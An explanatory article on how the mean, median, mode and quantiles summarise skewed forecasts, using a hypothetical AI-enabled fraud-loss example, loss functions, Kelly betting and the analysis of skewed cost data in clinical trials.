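# Choosing between the mean, the median and quantiles when reporting an AI forecast

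## How the mean, median, mode and quantiles summarise a forecast

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every possible outcome, which may be a date, a sum of money or a number of people. Statisticians call the full set of probabilities the predictive distribution. Forecasters of AI now publish these distributions fairly often. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, forecasts when AI systems will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding, and other models estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted crime. Most reports still lead with one number, the headline figure, and readers repeat it without the distribution.

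*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains why forecasters still report a single number when they have the whole distribution. Decisions, markets and reporting rules often call for one, a single number is easier to communicate, and tradition is part of the reason.

"The forecast" could be any of several numbers. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out that people asked for their "best prediction" are rarely told what "best" means. Some give the mean of their distribution, and others give the median, the mode or another quantile. For many AI forecasts, these numbers are far apart.

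### From uncertain inputs to a distribution

Most model-based forecasts get their distribution from Monte Carlo simulation. *Propagation of distributions using a Monte Carlo method*, a 2008 guide from OIML (the International Organization of Legal Metrology) and its partner bodies, sets out the procedure for measurement laboratories, and forecasters follow the same steps. The analyst writes down a model that links the output to its inputs and gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for each input, runs the model and records the result. It does this M times, then sorts the M results from lowest to highest. The share of results at or below any given value approximates the probability that the real quantity will be at or below that value.

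The sampling error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, M, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the analyst has to sample them jointly, or the output will have the wrong spread.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep progress accelerating with no extra hardware or human researchers. The model has six uncertain inputs, including the growth of research staff and the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. From these it computes two ratios, both of which must exceed one for the acceleration to sustain itself. Both exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of such an acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.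 In any Monte Carlo forecast, extra draws make the arithmetic more exact but do not correct a wrong model or a badly chosen input range.

### Four ways to summarise the draws

X is the uncertain quantity, and F(x) is the probability that X is at or below x. The density f(x) is the slope of F and is high where outcomes are relatively likely.

The mean, or expected value, is the average of all outcomes weighted by their probabilities: E(X) = ∫ x·f(x) dx. With simulation results, the analyst adds up the M outputs and divides by M.

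The quantile at level p is the value q below which a share p of the probability lies, so F(q) = p. A percentile is a quantile with p expressed in hundredths. In a list of 10,000 draws sorted from lowest to highest, the 90th percentile is roughly the 9,000th value. The median is the quantile at p = 0.5, so the outcome has a 50% chance of being above it.

The mode is the single most likely value, or, for a continuous quantity, the x at which f(x) reaches its peak.

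An extreme draw can move the mean a lot without changing the median. Suppose a simulation produces 2, 5, 10, 25 and 110. The median is 10 and the mean is 30.4. If the last draw were 210 instead, the mean would rise to 50.4, but the median would stay at 10 because 10 is still the middle value. The mode can't be read directly from the draws. In a continuous simulation practically no value occurs twice, so the analyst has to group the draws into bins or smooth them, and the resulting mode depends partly on how this is done.

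### The lognormal distribution and a fraud-loss example

A quantity has a lognormal distribution when it takes only positive values and its logarithm follows a normal distribution (bell curve). The distribution is defined by its median m and its log-scale standard deviation s, which is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. Because s measures spread in ratios, about 68% of the probability lies within a factor of exp(s) of the median.

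Taking logarithms preserves order, so each quantile of a lognormal forecast corresponds to a quantile of the bell curve. If the forecast has median m and its logarithm has standard deviation s, the quantile at level p is m·exp(s·z), where z is the standard normal quantile at the same level (1.2816 for the 90th percentile, 1.645 for the 95th). The mean is m·exp(s²/2). It exceeds the median because multiplying by a factor adds more than dividing by the same factor takes away. With s = 1.5, the outcomes one standard deviation above and below the centre of the log scale are 4.48 and 0.22 times the median, and the average of those two is 2.35 times the median.

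The mode is m·exp(−s²). Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density is −ln x − (ln x − ln m)²/(2s²), and its slope with respect to ln x is zero when ln x = ln m − s².

A hypothetical firm forecasts next year's loss from AI-enabled fraud as a lognormal distribution with a median of $10 million and a log-scale standard deviation of 1.5.

| Summary | Formula | Value ($ million) | Chance that the loss is lower |
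|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | m·exp(−s²) | 1.1 | 7% |
| Median | m | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | m·exp(s²/2) | 30.8 | 77% |
| 90th percentile | m·exp(1.2816·s) | 68.4 | 90% |
| 95th percentile | m·exp(1.645·s) | about 118 | 95% |

Someone at this firm could honestly report the forecast loss as $1 million (the mode), $10 million (the median) or $31 million (the mean). The loss falls below the mean 77% of the time, but the other 23% of cases include losses large enough to raise the mean to about three times the median.

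The loss has a 93% chance of exceeding the mode, even though the mode is often described as the "most likely" value. It is most likely only in the sense that a band $1 million wide around $1.1 million holds about 8% of the probability, against 2.7% for an equally wide band around the median. The mode also depends on the scale of the chart. If the firm plots the density of the logarithm of the loss, the curve is a symmetric bell with its peak at $10 million. Two correct charts of the same forecast can therefore peak at losses that differ by a factor of nine. The median and the other quantiles correspond to the same losses on both scales.

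The ratio of the mean to the median depends only on s. At s = 0.5 the mean is 13% above the median, a difference few readers would notice in a forecast. At s = 1 it is 65% above, and at s = 2 it is more than seven times the median.

### Why the summaries agree under symmetry and separate under skew

If a distribution is symmetric around a centre c and has a single peak, its mean, median and mode all equal c. Half of the probability lies on each side of c, so c is the median. Every outcome above c is matched by an equally likely one the same distance below, so the deviations cancel and the mean is also c. The mode is c because a peak anywhere else would have a mirror image on the other side, giving the distribution two peaks.

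Both conditions matter. If a symmetric forecast has two humps, say one if a regulation passes and one if it fails, its mean and median lie in the valley between them, possibly at a value that almost nobody expects. The argument also requires the mean to exist. OIML notes that some distributions have no mean, such as the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve with very heavy tails.

A distribution is skewed when one tail stretches further than the other, and right-skewed when the longer tail is on the side of high values. If the upper half of a symmetric curve is stretched to the right, half of the probability still lies below the old centre, so the median doesn't change, but the high outcomes are now higher, which raises the mean. From low to high, the order is mode, median, mean in every lognormal distribution and in most single-peaked right-skewed distributions. Left skew usually reverses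 this order. A forecast of a success rate close to 100% is a typical example of left skew, because the rate can fall much further than it can rise.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates the contrast in its statistics handbook with 10,000 random draws from each of several distributions. The mean, median and mode were 0.005, −0.010 and −0.144 for the normal distribution, and 1.677, 0.989 and 0.680 for the lognormal. A mode estimated from simulated data can be rough. NIST used the midpoint of the tallest histogram bar, which gave 0.680 for the lognormal, but the sample's mean and median fit a lognormal distribution with m = 1 and s = 1, whose mode is 0.37.

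### Why AI forecasts are so often skewed

Many AI forecasting models multiply their inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The researchers fitted distributions to experts' estimates of these factors and used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate yearly damage. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

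The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve, so products of many independent positive factors tend towards a lognormal. The spread also grows quickly, because the squares of the log-scale standard deviations add. Suppose the invented firm's central estimates are 50 groups of fraudsters, 20 attempts per group, a 1% success rate and $1 million per success, which multiply to $10 million. If each estimate is independently lognormal with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.75, it has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of 3.4, which is fairly good for this sort of question. The product of the four then has a log-scale standard deviation of 1.5, because 4 × 0.75² = 1.5². This is the fraud-loss distribution above, with a 90% range that extends a factor of almost 12 either side of the median.

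A limit on only one side also produces skew. Damage, headcounts and waiting times cannot fall below zero, but they have no comparable upper limit. Murray and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked experts how AI would change each factor. The answers varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities, which have to stay between 0 and 1.

Because growth compounds, symmetric uncertainty about a growth rate becomes skewed uncertainty about the resulting level. If something has an equal chance of growing by 0%, 50% or 100% a year, then after five years it will be 1, 7.6 or 32 times its starting size. The median is 7.6 and the mean is 13.5.

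Forecasts of dates can be skewed when each advance speeds up the next. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, treat AI progress as a series of improvements that arrive at random times, each of which multiplies capability and shortens the average wait for the next. Without randomness, their illustrative settings give a single date, 16.65 months away, at which capability in the model becomes infinite. With randomness, the date has a distribution whose shape depends on the size of the improvements. If each improvement adds 1%, the many short waits average out, and their formulas imply a nearly symmetric distribution with a standard deviation under one month. If each improvement is tenfold, the first wait alone averages 15 months, and the same formulas put the mean date at about 25 months and the median at about 21. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations,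 not forecasts of AI development, but the same kind of skew can arise whenever a few long waits make up most of the total, because a slow step can add a long delay while a fast one can save only the time it would have taken.

Division has a similar effect, even when the input is symmetric. One of Tadepalli's inputs measures how easily research tasks substitute for one another. He draws it uniformly between 0 and 0.83, then divides by one minus the value drawn. This is the same as multiplying by 1 at the bottom of the range, 1.7 at the midpoint and 5.9 at the top. The result, which he calls the capability returns, has a median of 2.01 and a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so the upper end is more than four times as far from the median as the lower end.

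His other ratio, the efficiency returns, has a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is also right-skewed, but each end of the interval is a factor of about 2.4 from the median, so it is almost symmetric on a log scale. A lognormal with that interval would have s of about 0.44 and a mean near 1.18, only about 10% above its median.

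## Matching the summary to the decision

Whether the firm should plan around $1 million, $10 million or $31 million depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the fraud forecast. A loss function S(x, y) measures how bad it is to act on the number x when the outcome is y, in money or whatever else the decision-maker cares about. For each candidate x, the forecaster averages S(x, Y) over the predictive distribution to get the expected loss. The best single number is the x that minimises this loss, which statisticians call the Bayes rule. Gneiting argues that anyone who requests a forecast should either disclose the loss function in advance or name the summary they want.

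### How a loss function leads to a summary

Suppose the loss is the squared error, (x − Y)². Its expected value has two parts:

E(x − Y)² = Var(Y) + (x − E(Y))²

The variance doesn't depend on x, so the forecaster can only reduce the second part, which is zero when x is the mean. Under squared error, one miss of 10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 1, which is why rare, very large outcomes influence the answer so much.

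Under absolute error, |x − Y|, the best number to report is the median. Raising x by a tiny amount h increases the error by h if the outcome is below x, which has probability F(x), and reduces it by h otherwise. Raising x therefore lowers the expected error until F(x) reaches one half, at the median. This depends only on which side of x the outcomes fall, not on how far away they are.

In many decisions a miss in one direction costs more than the same miss in the other. Let each unit of shortfall (the outcome is above x) cost a, and each unit of excess (the outcome is below x) cost b. Raising x by h now adds b·h to the cost with probability F(x) and saves a·h with probability 1 − F(x). The two effects balance when b·F(x) = a·(1 − F(x)), which gives

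F(x) = a/(a + b)

If each unit of shortfall costs a and each unit of excess costs b, the best number to report is the quantile at level a/(a + b). Only the ratio of the costs matters. If they are equal, the best number is the median, and if a shortfall costs three times as much as an equal excess, it is the 75th percentile. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes this asymmetric linear loss as central to quantile regression, the standard method for estimating quantiles from data.

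### Three decisions about the fraud loss

A vendor offers the firm a $20 million safeguard that would eliminate next year's fraud loss. Without it, the firm would lose $30.8 million on average. If a dollar counts the same in a good year as in a bad one, the firm should buy the safeguard, which would save it $10.8 million on average.

The firm should compare the $20 million price with the mean loss, not the median, because without the deal it pays the amount of the loss rather than a fixed penalty for having a bad year. A manager who used the median would turn the offer down, since the median loss is only $10 million. Declining would also save money in most years, because the loss exceeds $20 million in only 32% of them, but those years account for 85% of the mean loss. Health budgets work the same way, since the total bill is the mean cost per patient times the number of patients.

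The firm also has to decide how much cash to set aside if it does not buy the safeguard. Suppose each idle dollar costs 10 cents in forgone returns and each missing dollar costs 90 cents in emergency borrowing and penalties. Then a/(a + b) is 0.9, so the firm should hold the 90th percentile, $68.4 million. The expected cost of that reserve is $15.0 million, compared with $16.8 million for a reserve at the mean and $21.7 million for one at the median.

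The mean of this distribution is at its 77th percentile, so it would be the right reserve only if a missing dollar cost about 3.4 times as much as an idle one. The cost ratio deserves some care because the best reserve rises from $35 million at a ratio of 4 to $118 million at a ratio of 19.

For some decisions neither the mean nor any standard quantile is enough. Suppose the firm's bank can call in a loan if fraud losses pass $50 million in a year. The firm then needs the probability of passing $50 million, which is 14%. It can't get this from the mode, the median or the mean alone. Another lognormal forecast with the same $10 million median but a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5 would give a probability below 0.1%.

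Ehm and colleagues analyse this kind of decision as a bet on whether the outcome will exceed a threshold. Suppose the firm can pay $1 million for a contract that returns $8 million if the loss passes $50 million. The contract is worth buying if the chance of such a loss is above 12.5%. The chance is 14%, so the firm should buy. Equivalently, it should buy if the 87.5th percentile of the loss is above $50 million, and that percentile is $56 million. A reader who knew only the 90th percentile, $68.4 million, could tell that the chance was above 10% but not whether it was above 12.5%. If a report's readers face a known threshold, the report should give the probability of crossing it.

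### Scoring a forecast with the wrong loss

The same mismatch can occur when someone scores the forecasts afterwards. Gneiting demonstrated this with a simulation of a volatile asset. Each day's value is the square of a draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and the width of the curve changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows the width and always forecasts the correct mean. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. Their average scores over 100,000 forecasts were as follows (lower is better).

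| Forecaster | Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | The true mean for that day | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The statistician has the lower squared error, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error because the distributions are skewed. The median of each day's distribution is only 0.455 times its mean, so a forecast of the mean is too high on most days, and absolute error does not give the occasional very high value enough weight to make up for that. Someone with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median would have had an absolute error of 0.86, far better than the pessimist's.

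The absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, produces even stranger results. When the outcome is close to zero, any ordinary forecast is wrong by an enormous percentage, so the best strategy for this asset is to forecast a value close to zero every day. In three surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used this measure. Gneiting also notes that the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by both squared error and absolute percentage error. The two measures have different best estimates, so he calls minimising both at once impossible.

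An organisation without a written loss function can sometimes infer one from its users' preferences. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology did this for daily maximum temperatures. The bureau had asked its forecasters for a single temperature but had no policy on which summary to give. Its staff thought the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, which absolute error ranks the wrong way round. They also thought an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast was better than errors of 8°C and 4°C, because beyond a certain point a worse forecast hardly does more damage to the bureau's reputation. Squared error ranks that pair the wrong way round. The bureau chose Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors (here, up to 3°C) and linear for larger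 ones. The best forecast under Huber loss is a compromise between the mean and the median.

### Elicitability, and why the mode lacks it

A summary is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report it honestly. Formally, there must be a function S(x, y) of the report x and the outcome y whose expected value is smallest only when x is the true value of the summary, for every distribution in the class being considered. Squared error elicits the mean, and each quantile has a linear loss that weights overestimates and underestimates according to that quantile. With such a rule, an organiser can pay forecasters by their scores without giving them a reason to misreport, and can rank them on the summary they were asked to report.

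One test for elicitability uses mixtures. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of the two must have that value as well. The variance fails. A quantity that is certain to be 0 has zero variance, and so does one that is certain to be 10, but a fifty-fifty mixture of them has a variance of 25. Gneiting shows that conditional value-at-risk, the average of the outcomes beyond a chosen quantile, is not elicitable either, although it is popular in finance. An example would be the average fraud loss in the worst 5% of years. The sum of two different quantiles generally fails too, and so does the midpoint of a range such as the 5th to 95th percentile, which is half of such a sum. (Scoring the range itself is a separate matter.)

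The mode passes the mixture test but isn't elicitable for continuous quantities. Gneiting left open whether it was, and Heinrich's 2014 proof that it isn't relied on odd cases, such as a very tall spike containing almost no probability. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved that no suitable scoring rule exists even if every distribution has a continuous density with a single peak.

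The newer proof compares two densities that are almost flat between 0 and 10, one with a barely visible peak at 2 and the other with the same peak at 8. A scoring rule for the mode must give 2 the better expected score under the first density and 8 the better expected score under the second. But the two densities give nearly the same probability to every range of outcomes, so each report has nearly the same expected score under both. As the peaks flatten, the gap between the two reports shrinks, and in the limit 2 and 8 must have the same expected score. Repeating the argument for other intervals shows that the score cannot depend on the report.

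This problem doesn't arise when the outcomes are separate categories, such as which of four companies will release a product first. The organiser can pay only if the answer is correct, and the forecaster then does best by naming the most likely company. A forecast of a continuous quantity is almost never exactly right, so the organiser has to allow some margin, and the best report is the midpoint of the most probable band of that width. For the fraud loss, the best report is about $1.5 million with a margin of $1 million either side, and about $10 million with a margin of $10 million. The best report approaches the true mode, $1.1 million, only as the margin shrinks to zero, so it is hard to think of a practical decision that calls for the mode.

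### What people report as their "best prediction"

Economists have studied which summary forecasters give when nobody specifies one. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters collects both single predictions and probability distributions for GDP growth and inflation. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared the two in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*. Most of the single predictions were close to the centre of the same person's distribution. When they differed, the prediction tended to be more favourable about the economy than the mean, median or mode of that distribution. Part of the gap between a headline figure and the distribution behind it may therefore come from optimism rather than the choice of summary.

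*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) uses forecasts and outcomes to test whether people were reporting means, medians or modes. If people report means, their errors should average zero and should not be predictable from what they knew at the time. If they report medians, the outcome should be above the forecast as often as below it. The mode has no exact test of this kind, so the researchers used a summary that approaches the mode as a margin narrows.

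They applied these tests to nearly 4,000 answers from a New York Federal Reserve survey that asked people what they expected to earn in four months. The answers were consistent with the mode but not with the mean or the median. The Federal Reserve staff's own GDP forecasts fitted only the mean, as one might expect from economists who use models built around averages. Dimitriadis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kröger and Pierrot in which participants who had to reduce a distribution to one number most often chose the mode. They also cite a 1964 study in which people estimated modes and medians well but had trouble with means.

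This is a problem for anyone using expert guesses in a decision about money. If an expert believes the fraud distribution exactly and gives the mode when asked for a "best guess", the figure will be 29 times smaller than the mean, which the firm needs when it considers the safeguard. It is safer to ask for several quantiles and calculate the mean from a distribution fitted to them.

### Risk aversion and ruin

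The safeguard decision depended on the assumption that every dollar counts the same. Suppose instead that the firm starts each year with $100 million and goes bankrupt if it loses more. The chance of bankruptcy is about 6% in any one year, and 47% over ten years if the years are independent. To reduce that risk, the firm could reasonably pay $35 million a year for the safeguard, even though the safeguard saves $30.8 million a year on average. People buy insurance for the same reason, though premiums usually exceed expected claims.

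Economists represent this by replacing money with utility, a scale on which an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. The decision-maker then maximises expected utility. This still minimises expected loss, but the loss now rises faster than the number of dollars lost and includes the cost of bankruptcy. The mean in dollars is no longer enough, because expected utility also depends on the probability of each large loss. A report that gives only the mean is adequate for a large company that could easily absorb a $100 million loss, but not for one that the loss would bankrupt.

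People disagree about whether expected utility is the right standard. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* discusses philosophical work that allows a person to avoid risk even after converting outcomes into utility. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, calculates expected values but also evaluates its options under decision theories that allow for risk aversion, partly to find options that do well under all of them.

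### Bets that compound

Maximising the mean can also lead to poor decisions when gains and losses multiply. For example, a gambler might bet repeatedly on heads, at even odds, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, her expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2f per toss, so she maximises the mean by staking everything. Hsieh and Barmish (2017) point out in *On Kelly Betting* that this is true of any edge, however small. If she stakes everything on each of ten tosses, her mean wealth is 6.2 times her starting wealth, but she has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

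Wealth after n tosses is the starting sum multiplied by n random factors, so over a long run it is roughly lognormal. The median of log wealth is therefore close to its mean, which grows with each toss by the expected logarithm of one factor. A gambler who maximises expected log wealth thus comes close to maximising her median wealth. For this coin she maximises 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. After ten tosses her median wealth is 1.22 times the starting sum and her mean wealth is 1.48 times. This strategy is the Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly proposed in 1956.

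In 1961 Breiman showed that in the long run the same strategy also minimises the expected number of bets needed to reach a target. Ethier (2004), in *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune*, extended his earlier result about the median beyond the limiting case. Over short runs, the strategy doesn't always maximise the median. Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, derives the stakes that maximise the median or any other quantile. For three tosses of the 60% coin, his formula implies staking one third of wealth instead of the Kelly stake of one fifth, and the gap closes as the number of tosses grows.

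The economist Paul Samuelson objected to Kelly betting for decades. He argued that maximising expected log wealth is right for someone with logarithmic utility, but that a good long-run median doesn't guarantee it is right for anyone else. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, largely accepts the theory and defends the practice. He reports a simulation in which a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. Over 1,000 trials, Kelly betting produced a mean of $48,135 and a median of $17,269, but the worst result was $18. Halving the stakes cut the median to $8,043 and raised the worst result to $145. As in the safeguard decision, the median doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. Ziemba advises betting less and spreading the money over many independent bets.

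### Portfolios that share one uncertainty

Independence is also the usual reason for judging each project by its mean. Someone with many small, unrelated projects can expect good and bad surprises to cancel, so the total will be close to the sum of the means. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 firms, each with the fraud-loss distribution. One firm's loss has a standard deviation of $90 million. If the losses are independent, the average loss per firm has a standard deviation of only $2.8 million, and the insurer can set its premiums from the mean of $30.8 million with some confidence.

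If the losses are correlated, much of this protection disappears. For n losses that each have variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the average is σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Adding firms shrinks only the second term. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average stays above $28 million however many firms the insurer covers. The mean loss per firm is still $30.8 million, but the insurer now has to hold capital against a bad year for all its customers at once, and it needs a high quantile of the total loss to decide how much.

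A funder can make the same mistake with grants. Suppose each of twenty grants has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes is two whether or not the grants are related. But the chance of at least one success is 88% if the grants are independent, and only 10% if they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, such as a certain technology arriving within five years. Averaging over the portfolio doesn't reduce the risk that the assumption is wrong.

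Insurers already worry about this with AI, because many of their customers rely on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. A white paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, contrasts AI failures with natural catastrophes, because a flaw in a widely used model can cause losses across industries and regions, while a storm is limited to a particular place and time. The insurer Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents, but not events that could hit many customers at once.

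## Why health economists report mean costs although costs are skewed

An insurer with many customers sets its premiums from the mean loss because it pays the total. A public health service is in much the same position, so health economists settled on the mean, although many medical researchers were still analysing skewed costs in other ways in the 1990s.

The cost data usually come from clinical trials. Researchers record what each patient uses (staff time, drugs, nights in hospital), multiply each quantity by a unit price and add up the results. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Alongside Clinical Trials II* (Ramsey, Willke and Glick, 2015), a good-practice report for the health economics society ISPOR, links the growing number of trials that collect these data partly to countries that want evidence of economic value before they pay for a treatment. The costs are nearly always right-skewed, because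 a few patients have complications, second operations or very long stays.

### The argument from totals

Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, start from what a health planner needs to know, which is the total budget for treating everyone with the disease. That total is the number of patients times the arithmetic mean cost. Neither the median nor the geometric mean can replace the arithmetic mean in this calculation. (The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the costs, converted back into money.)

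Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, and each patient is equally likely to cost 1, 2 or 12. The median cost is 2, the geometric mean is 2.9 and the mean is 5. A planner who multiplied the median by 1,000 would budget 2,000, but the bill would be about 5,000. If the patients' costs are independent, the bill has a standard deviation of 157, so a bill near 2,000 is practically impossible.

Even a planner who wanted the median of the total bill would need the mean cost per patient. The sum of many independent costs roughly follows a bell curve, so its median is close to its mean, about 5,000. The mean total is the sum of the patients' mean costs, but adding up their median costs generally does not give the median total.

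Thompson and Barber give real figures from a trial of two operations for heavy menstrual bleeding. The last column shows the apparent saving from choosing resection, the cheaper operation.

| Summary of cost per patient | Endometrial resection | Hysterectomy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | £523 | £1,053 | £530 |
| Geometric mean | £683 | £1,100 | £417 |
| Arithmetic mean | £790 | £1,110 | £320 |

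Resection costs were more skewed, so the median understates them more. A hospital that switched to resection expecting to save £530 per patient would save about £320.

### What researchers were doing in 1995

*Analysis and interpretation of cost data in randomised controlled trials* (Barber and Thompson, 1998) reviewed 45 trials published in 1995 that had a cost figure for each patient.

| What the paper reported | Trials, out of 45 |
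|---|---|
| Mean or total cost in each group | 40 |
| Standard deviation of costs between patients | 9 |
| Any test or measure of precision for the cost difference | 25 |
| Confidence interval for the cost difference | 5 |
| Test comparing arithmetic means (t-test or analysis of variance) | 9 |
| Non-parametric test, such as a rank test | 8 |
| Conclusion about costs that the reported results justified | 16 |

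Nearly all the papers reported means, but many compared the groups badly. All 45 drew conclusions about which treatment cost less or whether costs differed. Twenty did so without any statistical analysis, and all 20 claimed a difference. One trial of midwife care, for example, reported a saving of 151 Australian dollars per delivery without indicating how precise that figure was. Among the papers that ran an analysis, the most common mistake was to treat a non-significant result as evidence that costs were equal. The count of 16 is generous, because Barber and Thompson did not mark papers down for using the wrong test.

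Researchers who chose the wrong test were often following standard advice. The BMJ's statistical guidelines recommended transforming highly skewed data or using "distribution free" methods. Thompson and Barber objected that this advice bases the choice of method on the shape of the data, even though each method compares a different quantity.

### Why rank tests and logarithms answer a different question

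The Mann-Whitney U test, the most common rank test, ranks the patients from both groups by cost and checks whether costs tend to be lower in one group. It uses only the order, so the most expensive patient counts the same whether their care costs 12 or 120. A t-test on the logarithms of the costs compares geometric means.

Rank tests and tests on the logarithms of costs can both favour the more expensive treatment. Suppose treatment A costs 1, 2 or 12 equally often and treatment B always costs 3. A random patient on A costs less than a patient on B two times out of three, so with enough patients a rank test will favour A. A test on logarithms will too, because A's geometric mean is 2.9, which is less than 3. But A costs 5 on average, so a hospital that moved 1,000 patients from B to A would pay about 2,000 more.

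In real trials, a comparison of mean costs can give a very different result from another test on the same data. In one trial that Thompson and Barber re-examined, patients with back pain cost £360 on average in a community exercise programme and £508 under usual care from their general practitioner. The 95% confidence interval for the £148 difference ran from −£146 to £442 (P = 0.32), so there was no evidence of a difference in means, but the Mann-Whitney test gave P = 0.02. In another trial, of hospital care at home after hysterectomy, the published comparison of geometric means gave P < 0.01, and a comparison of arithmetic means gave P = 0.1.

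An analyst can model costs on the log scale and convert the result back to a mean, but the conversion depends on the spread of the log costs as well as their centre. Lognormal costs with the same median can therefore have very different means. Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010) warn in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* that a wrong assumption about the errors on the log scale can bias the converted mean even in large samples. Zero costs also have no logarithm, and the common fix of adding a small constant to every cost performs poorly.

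### Estimating the mean from skewed data

A t-test on untransformed costs compares means but is strictly valid only for normally distributed data. Thompson and Barber considered it adequate in most realistic trials, because average costs across a reasonable number of patients are much less skewed than individual costs. They recommended checking it with the bootstrap when samples are small or the skew is extreme.

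To bootstrap a cost difference, the analyst resamples each group's observed patients with replacement, keeping the group the same size, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst calculates the difference in means, repeats this thousands of times and, in the simplest version, takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In the trial of the two operations, with 78 and 70 patients, the bootstrap gave an interval of £192 to £426 and the t-test £204 to £437. However, the bootstrap can't account for costs that no patient in the trial had. If a complication affects one patient in 500 and the trial enrolled 70, probably none of them had it, so no resample would include its cost.

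Some statisticians proposed fitting a lognormal distribution instead and calculating the mean as m·exp(s²/2), which uses the data more efficiently if costs are lognormal. Briggs, Nixon and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Parametric modelling of cost data*, using simulations based on theoretical distributions and three large sets of real costs. The sample mean was always unbiased. It was somewhat less efficient than the lognormal estimate when costs were lognormal, but the lognormal estimate could perform "appallingly" when they were not.

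The formula can be far off because it exponentiates the variance of the logarithms, which very low costs raise as much as very high ones do. For costs of 1, 2 and 12 in equal proportions, the formula happens to give 4.99, close to the true mean of 5. If the cheapest patients cost 0.1 instead of 1, the true mean falls to 4.7 but the formula gives 9.4. Briggs and colleagues concluded that the sample mean is generally the better choice when the true shape of the distribution is unknown, especially if there are too few data to model it in detail.

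### Choosing by expected net benefit

A health service still has to decide what to do when one treatment looks better on average but the difference isn't statistically significant. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that it should adopt the treatment with the higher expected net benefit anyway. Net benefit puts health and money on one scale:

B = λ·E − C

Here E is the health effect, C is the cost and λ is the amount the payer will spend for one unit of effect. Health economists usually measure E in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

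Suppose a new treatment's estimated net benefit is £500 per patient higher than the old one's, with a standard error of £400. The P value is 0.21, so a committee that required significance would keep the old treatment. But without other evidence, the chance that the new treatment is better is about 89%, and keeping the old one forgoes an expected £500,000 for every 1,000 patients. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post on Claxton's paper, sets out the premises that the payer has to choose a treatment now, that a mistake costs the same in either direction, and that it makes no difference which treatment is already in use.

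Uncertainty matters in this framework because it determines whether more research is worth paying for. *Bayesian approaches to the value of information* (Claxton, 1999) gives the example of a drug that costs $5,000 more than its rival and adds 0.2 QALYs. At $30,000 per QALY, its expected net benefit is $1,000 per patient. With good existing evidence and 1,000 patients a year, removing all uncertainty would be worth $9.2 million. With poor evidence it would be worth $16.4 million, and with poor evidence and 5,000 patients a year, $81.8 million. Testing at a fixed significance level would apply the same standard of proof in all three cases.

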